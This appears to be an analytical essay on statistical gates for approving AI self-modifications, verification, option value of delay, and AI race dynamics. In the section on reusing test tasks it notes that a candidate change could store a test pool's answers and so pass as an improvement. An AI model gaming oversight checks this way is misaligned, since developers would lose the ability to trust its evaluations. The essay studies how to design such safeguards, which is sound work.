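Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, and Δ is the number of standard deviations between the average safe and unsafe scores, which Kaivanto's model calls d′. Suppose there are a million candidates and B is 1. The best policy divides B evenly, so the gate may accept one unsafe candidate in a million, and its cutoff must be 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe score. If Δ is 1, that cutoff is 3.75 standard deviations above the average safe score, and only about 87 in a million safe candidates reach it. If Δ is 3, the cutoff is 1.75 standard deviations above the safe average, and about 39,800 in a million get through.

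| Candidates tested (B = 1) | Ceiling, Δ = 0.1 | Ceiling, Δ = 1 | Ceiling, Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3 | 9 | 75 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 33 | 2,360 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.6 | 87 | 39,800 |

The first of these columns is not far-fetched. On three simulated robots, Scrivens measured separations between 0.06 and 0.09.

### How much the ceiling rules out

The mathematics holds under its assumptions, but the ceiling of 87 is less alarming than it looks because it limits the number of accepted changes, not their value. If each of the 87 improved performance by 1%, the system would end at 2.4 times its starting level.

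The risk total B adds up the false acceptance rates as though every candidate were unsafe. If only one candidate in a thousand is unsafe, a developer willing to accept one unsafe change on average over the whole run could set B at 1,000. With Δ still at 1, the gate would then accept about 18,300 safe candidates. Scrivens's result limits improvement most when unsafe proposals are common, or when the developer doesn't know how common they are and must plan for the worst.

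A developer can also reduce the overlap by collecting more independent evidence of the same quality on each candidate. Δ grows with the square root of the amount of evidence, so nine times as much raises Δ from 1 to 3 and the ceiling from 87 to 39,800. To accept half of all safe candidates, a gate with B = 1 needs a Δ of 3.09 for a thousand candidates and 4.75 for a million, so a thousandfold increase in candidates requires 2.4 times as much evidence on each. This agrees with the sample sizes for the Statistical Gödel Machine. More evidence doesn't help with a harm that the test can't detect, because repeating the test leaves the overlap unchanged.

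Scrivens acknowledges that the impossibility result does not cover every budget. If δₙ shrinks only as 1/(n ln² n), the false acceptance rates still have a finite sum, but the best possible gate can keep accepting safe changes forever. This exception matters more in theory than in practice, because the ceiling for a given number of candidates applies however the budget is divided. With Δ at 1, a million candidates and a total budget of 1, the ceiling is still 87.

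The proof also assumes that candidates differ by continuous amounts, as the weights of a neural network do. Scrivens says the result may not apply when changes come from a discrete set. An agent that rewrites its instructions or code makes discrete changes, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the self-editing agents in most of the experiments so far.

### Whether real models can have sound verification

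Scrivens proposes to avoid the ceiling by verifying changes mathematically instead of classifying them by their test results. A verification method is sound if it never accepts an unsafe change. The proposed method starts from a version of the system that passes every scenario in a fixed list by some margin, m. It also needs a number L such that changing the weights by a distance x changes the system's behaviour by at most L times x. Any change smaller than m/L can't use up the margin, so the gate can accept it without a test. When the system reaches the edge of this safe region, someone checks it again in full and draws a new region around it.

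*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) tests this on one small robot controller with 240 adjustable numbers. The margin was 0.326 and L was 44.57, so the gate accepted changes smaller than 0.0073. It accepted all 500 changes in the run, and none was unsafe.

Those changes were about 30 times smaller than those the competing classifiers had to judge. The same method would accept fewer than one in a million changes of the larger size. In the theory paper's comparison, verification accepts 500,000 changes in a million and classification accepts 87, but the first figure assumes changes small enough for verification to accept half of them. A long series of tiny approved steps can still move a system far from its starting point, but each new region needs another full check.

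The guarantee is unconditional only where L is a proven limit. Scrivens has proven limits for controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, but used estimates of L for a simulated robot arm with obstacles and for a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, which Scrivens trained further by adjusting 1.26 million added parameters. In one of five runs with the robot arm, the method accepted six unsafe changes out of 400.

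A sound proof also depends on the definition of safety. The language model counted as safe if it passed a test of ten harmful prompts, and it passed every time. When Scrivens used 50 prompts instead, 20 of the 49 full checks failed and the final model did not meet the standard. The quick distance check still accepted 75.5% of training steps, down from 79%. Scrivens takes this as evidence that the method works with any safety test, but it also means the quick check kept accepting steps in a run where many full checks failed. At present, sound verification is available for small controllers with exact definitions of safety, but not for the general behaviour of a large model.

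### Limiting the share of bad updates

Gao and colleagues relax the standard itself. Their gate, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted updates that are bad, so it allows more bad updates as it accepts more updates overall. An update counts as bad if it lowers the true score by at least a set amount, which was 10 percentage points in their experiments. The limit on the expected share of bad updates was 30%.

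The gate saves power by becoming more lenient as it accepts more. If it has already accepted nine changes and the next one is bad, that one makes up at most a tenth of the total. It therefore uses up only a tenth as much of the allowance as it would have done as the first acceptance, and the gate can afford a significance level ten times as high. With 30 rounds and an equal share of the allowance for each, the level in any round is

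1% × (number of changes accepted so far + 1).

After four acceptances the level is 5%. With the same total budget of 30%, Wu and colleagues' rule would leave the tenth test with a level of 0.27%. TRUST also lets a language model shift the allowance towards candidates that look promising. If the model judges poorly, it wastes power but doesn't break the guarantee, because the gate sets the level before the test results are available.

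A limit on the share of bad updates still allows large total losses. Five accepted changes that each lose nine points would make the system 45 points worse, but the share of bad updates would still be zero because no single change counts as bad. Regulators of medical algorithms have to deal with the same kind of gradual decline. The limit also applies to an average over possible runs, so one unlucky run can contain a far larger share of bad updates.

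### Reusing the same test tasks

All these guarantees need care when the gate reuses tasks. Wu and colleagues allow a gate to draw at random from a fixed pool in every round, but the guarantee then covers only performance on that pool, so a change that stores the pool's answers could count as a real improvement. TRUST adds an allowance for candidates that have come to fit the tasks, but Gao and colleagues have no method for estimating from data how large it should be.

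*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gate called REUSE that keeps its guarantee for new tasks. The proposer sees only which candidate was accepted, if any, and no scores or individual results. It can therefore learn about the test tasks only from the list of past decisions, and there are finitely many possible lists. Given any one list, the proposer's method and its own separate data determine the next candidates, with no further information from the test tasks. REUSE can therefore treat the tasks as fresh for each list, provided it divides the error budget among all possible lists.

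If the gate has accepted p changes before round t, and each round offers K candidates, there are C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ possible lists, where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p rounds that ended in an acceptance. With a total budget α, each comparison gets

α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹].

The extra factor of K accounts for the choice among the candidates in the current round. These shares sum to at most α over every round, list and candidate, so by the union bound the probability of any error is also at most α.

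Each comparison's share of the error budget shrinks quickly. With a budget of 5% and eight candidates per round, a comparison in the first round gets 0.16%. In the tenth round, after three acceptances, it gets about 7 in 100 billion. But the smallest gain the gate can reliably detect depends on the logarithm of the share, so it grows much more slowly. With 2,000 test tasks, and two versions that differ on a tenth of them, Sun and colleagues' formula puts it at 2.7 percentage points in the first round and 4.9 in the tenth. In round 200, if the gate has still accepted only three changes, it is 6.3. Early improvements of several points pass easily, but a mature system that improves by half a point at a time would stall unless the developer had a far larger test set. Withholding the scores also means the proposer needs separate tasks to learn from its failures.

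### Which losses each standard suits

In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) explains the Statistical Gödel Machine's limit on the chance of any false acceptance by saying that an accepted edit is irreversible. Wu and colleagues note that a developer can often restore an earlier version, although this doesn't recover the resources already used or the opportunities missed. Where restoring works and errors are modest, a limit on the chance of even one mistake is hard to justify. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, a total budget reduced error compared with testing each candidate at 5%, but at least 98.7% of that reduction came from runs whose only false acceptances had no effect on performance. Avoiding such changes has little benefit unless adopting a useless change is itself expensive.

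A limit on the share suits a system that makes many small decisions that someone can later reverse or improve on. If three in a hundred accepted prompt edits are slightly harmful and the other 97 help, the system is still much better overall. A limit on the total suits changes that later versions will build on and that nobody can easily remove, especially when there are few such changes or many test tasks.

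A limit on the share of accepted changes that are bad is wrong for irreversible ruin, because the number of bad changes it allows grows with the number of good ones accepted. Suppose a system accepts 100 changes, 5% of them are bad, and each bad one has a 10% chance of destroying everything of value. The chance of surviving all five is 59%. If 30% are bad, which is the limit in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the chance of survival is about 4%. The good changes cannot offset this, since ruin wipes out their benefits too. A 5% limit on the chance of accepting any bad change would keep the chance of survival at 95% or more.

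Even that protection holds only if the test measures the ruinous event. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't limit catastrophic losses, because it applies to the average score. A candidate could raise the average on every benchmark, pass at the strictest level and still cause a disaster once in 100,000 uses. A developer worried about a particular disaster needs either a separate limit on it, with a test that can detect it, or a ban on the changes that could cause it.

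## When waiting is worth paying for

A developer who is unsure about a change can postpone the decision. Postponing has a benefit if the developer learns something in the meantime and can still accept the change afterwards. Economists call this benefit option value. The break-even formulas leave it out because they include delay only as a cost, as part of k.

### One period of waiting

Suppose a change has a 70% chance of being good, in which case it yields 10 in each of two periods. Otherwise it causes a single loss, L. If the developer waits one period, it becomes clear which kind of change it is, and the developer accepts it only if it is good. On average,

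accepting now is worth 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × L = 14 − 0.3L,

waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7.

Waiting gives up the first period's gain, which averages 7, and avoids an average loss of 0.3L. It is therefore better only when L is more than about 23.

| Loss from a bad change | Accept now | Wait one period | Refuse for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| 30 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| 60 | −4 | 7 | 0 |

When the loss is 30, accepting is worth 5, refusing is worth 0, and waiting is worth 7. A developer who compares only accepting with refusing will mistakenly accept instead of waiting.

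The threshold of 23 stays the same however long a good change would last. If it yielded 10 in each of a hundred periods, waiting one period would still give up 7 and avoid a loss of 0.3L. A large total gain is therefore no reason to skip a short wait, as long as the wait takes away only one period's gain. Each further period gives up another 7, so if finding out takes three periods, the loss has to exceed 70 for waiting to be worthwhile.

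*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) applied this reasoning to wild land that someone wants to develop. Nobody can turn a built-up valley back into wilderness, and people may learn only later how much the wilderness was worth. The economist Claude Henry published the same idea that year. Environmental economists call it quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

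Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calculate the option value by subtracting the value of a wait that brings no information from the value of one that does. In the example, the wait that brings information is worth 7. After the other wait, the developer would have to decide without it in the second period. If the loss is 10, that wait is worth 4, so the option value is 3. If the loss is 30, refusing is better, so that wait is worth nothing and the option value is 7.

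The option value is positive even when the loss is 10 and accepting at once is clearly right. Fisher and Hanemann corrected a critic who had confused the option value with the overall advantage of waiting, which can be negative. Arrow and Fisher had never claimed that an irreversible action is always wrong. Irreversibility lowers the value of acting now, but acting now can still be best.

Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty* made similar reasoning popular in business economics. A firm that can't recover the cost of a factory, but can postpone building it, should demand more than a small expected profit before it starts. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, discusses how this kind of option value relates to the environmental kind.

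### When the conditions fail

Waiting has this advantage only if the loss is hard to reverse and information arrives during the wait even though no one is using the change.

If the developer can undo a bad change after losing 5, accepting now is worth 14 − 0.3 × 5 = 12.5, compared with 7 for waiting. The developer knows no more about the change, which is just as likely to be bad as before. A better way to restore old versions can therefore replace a waiting period, provided the developer has tested that it works.

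If the developer learns nothing during the wait, it faces the same gamble later, having lost one period's gain. Weak information is not much better. Suppose the wait exposes only half of the bad changes and never makes a good one look bad. Waiting is then worth 7 − 0.15L, exactly half the value of accepting now. Waiting is never the best choice in this example, because accepting is better when its value is positive and refusing is better when that value is negative. A three-month freeze therefore needs a plan for what the developer will learn during it.

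Sometimes a developer can learn whether a change is bad only by putting it into use. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company has to drill some wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. They argue that environmental questions are usually different, because biologists can study the plants on a piece of land without anyone building on it. Both cases occur with AI. A developer can measure a coding agent's accuracy on held-out tasks before release, but may not discover how users will misuse it until after release.

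When only use teaches, a limited trial can beat waiting. Suppose the developer gives the change to a tenth of users for one period, a bad change does a tenth of the damage, and the trial always reveals it. The trial is worth

0.7 × (1 + 10) − 0.3 × L/10 = 7.7 − 0.03L.

At a loss of 30, the trial is worth 6.8, compared with 5 for accepting the change for everyone and 0 for waiting. The trial is the best choice for any loss between about 23 and 257.

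The value of waiting depends on how much use it takes to learn, as Fisher and Hanemann stress. If a trial on a tenth of users has only a one-in-ten chance of revealing a bad change, it is worth at most 0.5 when the loss is 30, and releasing the change to everyone is better. A small trial suits faults that show up in any hundred conversations, but not those that appear once in a million.

Delay can also cause irreversible harm. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy may be as irreversible as the damage the policy is meant to prevent. Suppose the change would repair a fault that is deleting users' files, and each period of delay destroys files worth 5 on average. Waiting is then worth 2 instead of 7, and it is the better choice only if the loss from a bad change exceeds 40. In such cases, irreversibility alone is not a reason for caution, because both choices are irreversible.

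### Economic models of adopting AI

Several economists have modeled how quickly a society or a company should adopt AI when it may turn out to be harmful or soon out of date. Their reasons for waiting or not waiting also apply to approving a single self-modification, but we can't use the waiting times in their models to decide how long a gate should hold a candidate. An economy may take decades to adopt a technology and may be unable to give it up, whereas a developer can often restore yesterday's prompt in minutes.

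Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster at an unpredictable time. Some of the sectors using it would then be unable to switch back, and a more capable technology would do more damage. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology will cause one. The best policy is to adopt the new technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, then in the others as confidence grows.

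In one illustration, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. The damage is one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back. By Bayes' rule, the probability falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3% after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

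Faster improvement can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. It makes a later disaster larger, and it makes the distant benefits so great that a few years' delay removes only a small part of them. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same rate however little it uses the technology, on the grounds that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows how much their conclusions depend on this assumption. In Gans's two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of adoption, rising from zero with no adoption to certainty with full adoption.

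Suppose AI brings a gain of 1 per period, but with 60% probability it also does damage of 2 per period. One period of full use then loses 0.2 on average, so society should not adopt AI if it learns nothing from using it. But if the first period reveals whether AI is harmful, and society can abandon a harmful technology, the second period brings a gain of 1 with 40% probability, or 0.4 on average. Ignoring discounting, adopting is then worth 0.2 overall, even though AI is more likely than not to be harmful.

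Gans compares this with "lab learning", where tests reveal harm without anyone adopting the AI. An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI even with nothing more to learn, and a pessimist is someone who wouldn't.

| How society learns | Effect on early adoption if society can reverse it | Effect if society can't reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for some pessimists |
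| Through tests without use | No effect | Slower for an optimist, no effect for a pessimist |

The case for waiting is thus narrower than the precautionary argument suggests. It applies to people who would otherwise have gone ahead, and only where adoption is irreversible. Gans also thinks that tests work well for drugs and building materials but can miss effects that depend on how people change their behaviour, such as students losing motivation because AI can write their essays.

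Real developers learn both from using a technology and from the passage of time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that learns in both ways as it decides how far to scale up a technology, which it can't scale back. The firm either bears less of the harm than society does or keeps more of the gain, and the regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn.

They prove that the policy with the best worst-case result is a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. The firm is more eager to scale up than society is, so if it chooses to stay below the cap, it must have learned something that would make society hold back too. The regulator therefore only needs to stop the firm from going too fast. For AI updates, the nearest equivalent is a limit on how many users a new version may reach each week, which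 the developer raises as evidence accumulates.

In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) looks at a single company that can deploy an AI system now, run a pilot, or wait. Deploying costs money that the company can't recover, and the installed system benefits from only part of the later progress in AI. A pilot earns nothing directly, but it teaches the company skills that make a later deployment more valuable.

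In one of Tewari's examples, deployment costs 2, a pilot costs 0.12, and the company expects AI to improve by 80% by the next period. If the installed system captures a fifth of that improvement, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and deploying now −0.098, so rapid progress can be a reason to experiment more while committing later. But if the system captures four-fifths, because the company can easily replace the underlying model, deploying now is the best choice, worth 0.358.

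Tewari, who works at an investment firm that specialises in AI, chose the numbers to illustrate the model, not to describe real companies. No deployment in the model harms anyone. Waiting protects the company from buying a system that soon becomes outdated, a much smaller worry than a disaster.

The more widely useful rule is that a pilot beats waiting only if the expected value of its lessons exceeds its cost. Lessons that apply to just one model lose their value when the next model arrives. A developer approving self-modifications therefore gains more from a trial that produces new test cases for every later candidate than from one that only shows whether a single edit works.

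### The case for a short, late pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026), a philosopher known for early work on the dangers of AI, asks when people should launch AI far more capable than themselves if the only aim is to benefit those alive today. He compares the decision to risky surgery for a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could cure ageing, delay would cause irreversible losses, just as a failed launch would.

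The simplest calculation compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 more years on average. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Suppose the launch kills everyone with probability x and otherwise succeeds. It raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. The result doesn't rest entirely on such long lives. If success added only 20 years, launching would still raise life expectancy at any risk below a third.

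Launching now or never are not the only choices, however. Bostrom next supposes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Another year of waiting then helps if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than the chance that a person dies during that year and so misses a launch that would have succeeded. His formula gives these results when the risk starts at 50%:

| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
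|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |

If research makes hardly any progress, waiting brings too little information or protection to be worth the deaths. If it moves very fast, a short wait is enough. The longest delays make sense when the rate of progress is between these extremes.

Bostrom then argues that the timing of a pause matters as much as its length. Before anyone has built an AI with general abilities like a person's, safety researchers have to guess what it will be like. Once it exists, they can examine it and use it to help with their work. He expects this to bring a burst of progress, which slows after a year or so as researchers solve the easier problems. He advises moving quickly until such a system exists, then pausing before full deployment. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few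 months and a few years.

If tests can show how dangerous the system is, it is better to base the launch date on the results than to fix it in advance. In a version of the model with repeated safety tests, the developer launches early if the system keeps passing and waits longer if it keeps failing. The flexible date has no benefit if the people in charge would launch regardless of the results.

Bostrom finds that giving less weight to the distant future, or assuming that extra years matter less to people who already have many, usually makes the best delay longer, but not very long. Better medicine would have a larger effect. If people became confident that a treatment would soon cut age-related decline by 90%, a 50-year wait would lead to about as many deaths as a wait of less than 10 years does now.

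Bostrom also lists ways in which a pause could do more harm than good. It might come too early, and people might then refuse to pause again when it would help. It might move the work to rivals who do not wait, or each new group of decision-makers might extend it until it became permanent. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Whose lives count

The strongest objections concern what the calculation leaves out. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, points out that it covers only people alive today, and mainly the length and quality of their lives. Many people also want humanity to continue after them. Bostrom considers people's concern for their children and grandchildren, but only those who already exist. Haggstrom also objects that the paper never mentions consent. A patient can agree to risky surgery, but a launch would put everyone at risk, including those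 who would refuse. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before a launch.

The first problem is easier to see under an alternative reading in footnote 21 of Bostrom's paper, where the probability of catastrophe stands for the expected share of the population that dies. The formula therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, with the remaining 3% living for 1,400 years. Few people would accept a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live longer. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations has reason to think a 97% chance of extinction is worse, because the surviving 3% could rebuild.

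One could reply that deliberately sacrificing some people for others is wrong in a way that a risk shared by everyone is not. That distinction is reasonable, but the formula can't represent it. The formula shows when a launch would raise life expectancy, but a launch that does so can still be unacceptable.

In 2003, Bostrom considered everyone who might ever live and reached almost the opposite practical conclusion, that reducing the risk of extinction matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. If humanity's future could last a billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10 million years.

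The two arguments are consistent. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone who cares only about existing people would have to balance safety against the deaths that delay causes. In the table above, a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year leads to a launch after 8.8 years, with a 32% chance of killing everyone. Waiting another 50 years would reduce that chance to about 2%, but most people alive today would be dead by then, so the delay isn't worthwhile under the 2026 calculation. If future generations count equally, the extra safety far outweighs the 50-year delay. So two people who agree on every probability can still disagree by decades about how long to wait.

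## How competition changes the price of delay

Without competition, a developer that delays a change loses only the benefit of that change during the delay. If a rival is building similar systems, the developer may also lose its lead. A less careful company may then reach the next stage of AI first, so one developer's caution can raise the total risk.

### Racing by taking fewer precautions

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of skill and chooses a precaution level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its precaution level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winning team's precaution level. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster for everyone. A team that wins with a precaution level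 of 0.7 therefore has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the team's "enmity". At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 the team doesn't care who wins.

Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Taking slightly fewer precautions makes a team more likely to win, but also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when

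precaution level = range of skill / (enmity × number of teams),

up to a maximum of 1. The range of skill is the gap between the weakest and strongest possible team, on the same scale as precautions. When the range is wide, skill mostly decides the race, so cutting corners gains little. More teams mean fewer precautions because a team in a crowded race would rarely have won anyway, and so has less to lose by taking risks.

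With a range of 1, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Knowing more about the race makes it more dangerous here, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners. Extra teams usually add risk too, but they sometimes reduce it. If the range of skill is 10 and each team knows only its own skill, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

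These teams choose once and can't respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. If the leading firm gets ahead of the safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both race when the risk is low. When it is high, they can keep to the pace of safety research, and nonstop racing is no longer stable.

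At intermediate levels of risk, it can be stable for both firms to race or for both to keep to the safe pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. In one of the paper's examples, a leader whose rival always races earns 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up. Both firms would earn more if both kept to the safe pace, but neither can bring that about alone.

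In this model, if firms can hide their best AI systems for long enough, one can build a large lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Seeing a rival's progress is more useful when a firm can still react to it. However, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Racing to Ruin* that faster detection can backfire, because each firm may prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. If the firms in their model trust each other too little, neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

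Competition also weakens the case for waiting for more information. A firm with no rivals can postpone an irreversible decision and keep the option to choose later. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this reason to wait largely disappears in a race to build AI with general human abilities. A catastrophe would hurt the firm whoever caused it, so the risk of one gives the firm no reason to prefer coming second.

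### When a rival may overtake

Suppose caution cuts a developer's own risk of causing a disaster from 10% to 4%. The extra time also gives a rival with a 20% risk a probability s of arriving first, and whoever arrives first determines the outcome. The total risk with caution is

(1 − s) × 4% + s × 20% = 4% + 16% × s.

This is less than 10% only if s is below 37.5%.

The calculation assumes that the rival would not overtake a developer who skipped the extra caution. If the rival had a 20% chance of overtaking that developer anyway, the risk without caution would be 12%, and caution would help if s were below 50%.

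The limit also depends on the rival's risk and on how it responds:

| Rival | Caution lowers total risk if s is below |
|---|---|
| Has a 40% risk | 16.7% |
| Has a 20% risk | 37.5% |
| Has a 50% chance of copying the caution, which would cut its risk from 20% to 8% | 60% |
| Has a 12% risk | 75% |
| Is certain to copy the caution, cutting its risk to 8% | Any value |

In the last case, even the rival is safer than the developer would have been without caution, so it no longer matters who arrives first.

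A long lead keeps s small. Suppose the rival has the same chance of catching up each month and takes 12 months on average. Caution can delay the developer by about 5.6 months before s reaches 37.5%. If the rival takes two months on average, the limit is about four weeks.

A developer who overestimates the rival's recklessness will give up caution too easily. Suppose s is 50% and the rival's true risk is 12%. Caution would lower the total risk from 10% to 8%, but a developer who believes the rival's risk is 20% will calculate that caution raises the total to 12% and will skip it. Two equally careful companies can make this mistake about each other. Each then runs a 10% risk to stay ahead of a rival it wrongly believes is reckless, when both could have run a 4% risk.

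The example also assumes that arriving first stops the rival from causing a disaster later. If both companies release their systems anyway, and each can independently cause a disaster, the total risk of disaster is 28% without the developer's caution and 23.2% with it. Caution then helps even if the rival is certain to arrive first. Most approvals of self-modifications are closer to this case, because approving a faulty edit to one company's coding agent does not stop another company from approving one of its own.

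### What delay costs the developer and everyone else

A developer that loses its lead also loses sales, even if the rival's product is just as safe. Suppose the developer earns 1 if it arrives first without a disaster, and nothing otherwise. On average it earns 0.9 without caution and (1 − s) × 0.96 with caution, where s is the chance that caution loses it the lead. Caution is therefore profitable only if s is below 6.25%. When s is between 6.25% and 37.5%, caution makes everyone safer but costs the developer money.

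Most of those lost sales go to the rival, so they are not a loss to society. Society loses the benefit that users go without during the delay, which may be small if they can buy something nearly as good. But society can also lose more than the company does. A company that spends an extra month approving a security fix may lose few customers, while those who stay suffer break-ins that the fix would have prevented.

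In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how far private and joint incentives might differ when AI speeds up AI research. Gan considers three labs racing from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. More capable systems make research faster and more dangerous, while safety research gradually lowers the danger. In the main scenario, the race takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe.

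Gan calculates how much another month of delay must reduce risk before a lab will accept it. A racing lab will accept the month only if it lowers the cumulative hazard, a running total of the monthly risk rates, by 0.083, which would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 25% to about 27.2%. Three labs deciding together would accept it for a reduction of only 0.0025, which would raise that chance to about 25.06%.

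A racing lab's threshold of 8.3% a month has three parts. The ordinary cost of receiving profits later accounts for 0.25 percentage points. Another 0.5 arises because one lab's slowdown removes only a third of the risk that a slowdown by all three would remove. The remaining 7.5 reflects the value of a better chance of beating the other labs to commercial leadership.

| Policy | Probability of catastrophe |
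|---|---|
| All three labs race | 75% |
| One lab slows to the best common pace and the others respond | 57% |
| All slow down, with at most 12 months' delay | 47% |
| All slow to the best common pace, taking 69 months | 6% |

A lab that holds back alone achieves only 27% of the reduction that a common rule would. The other two labs slow down a little in response, cutting research from 50% to 35% of their computing power.

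These figures are illustrative and depend heavily on the scenario's assumptions. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, then sets the strength of competition to produce that result. If the catastrophe risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the racing lab's threshold is about seven times the joint one instead of 33 times. The joint threshold leaves out customers' gains from better AI and the harm a catastrophe would do outside the labs, so it isn't the full social cost of delay.

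Slowing down helps in this model only because safety research continues in the meantime. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, a slower race would mean more months of using dangerous systems, and even a rule common to all the labs would not slow the race.

### A reason to hurry or an excuse

Competition can justify approving changes faster. A developer with a short lead over a much more dangerous rival may reduce total risk by staying ahead, particularly if it can use the lead to make later systems safer. A developer may also be right to drop a test that takes two weeks and almost never changes a decision.

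But the same reasoning can create the danger it describes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they found falling behind a rival unacceptable. If several countries reason this way, each adds its own risk. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common assumption that racing is a country's best choice whatever its opponent does, partly because racing makes the opponent more likely to race.

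*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), an experiment with human players, gives some support to this concern. Players chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on what their opponent had done before, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. The experiment did not test company boards, but it suggests that telling a developer it is losing can make it less careful even if its view of the danger stays the same.

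In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies use a supposed arms race with China to justify abandoning the risk thresholds engineers developed for nuclear systems, and that unreliable military AI could weaken the country it is meant to protect. Those thresholds date from an actual arms race. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the ordinary risks of daily life. He thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure risks and society should decide which to accept.

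This history shows that a country can set risk limits during an intense rivalry, so a race alone doesn't justify weaker limits. We can't infer from it whether a particular AI developer has a dangerous rival close behind.

Some companies have written exceptions for competition into their safety policies. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar exception, on the grounds that Anthropic's contribution to the total risk would then be small.

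That last argument is weak when both companies release their systems. In the example above, dropping caution adds 6 percentage points of risk if the rival is safe, and still adds 4.8 points if the rival has a 20% risk. A dangerous rival reduces the developer's share of the total risk, but only slightly reduces the amount of risk the developer adds. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is the better test, though a company that wants to move faster is poorly placed to judge whether it has met that condition.

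### Limits that apply to everyone

If the main harm from caution is falling behind rivals, a limit that applies to all of them can remove much of that harm. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research can catch up. The leaders of several competing companies soon voiced their support, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

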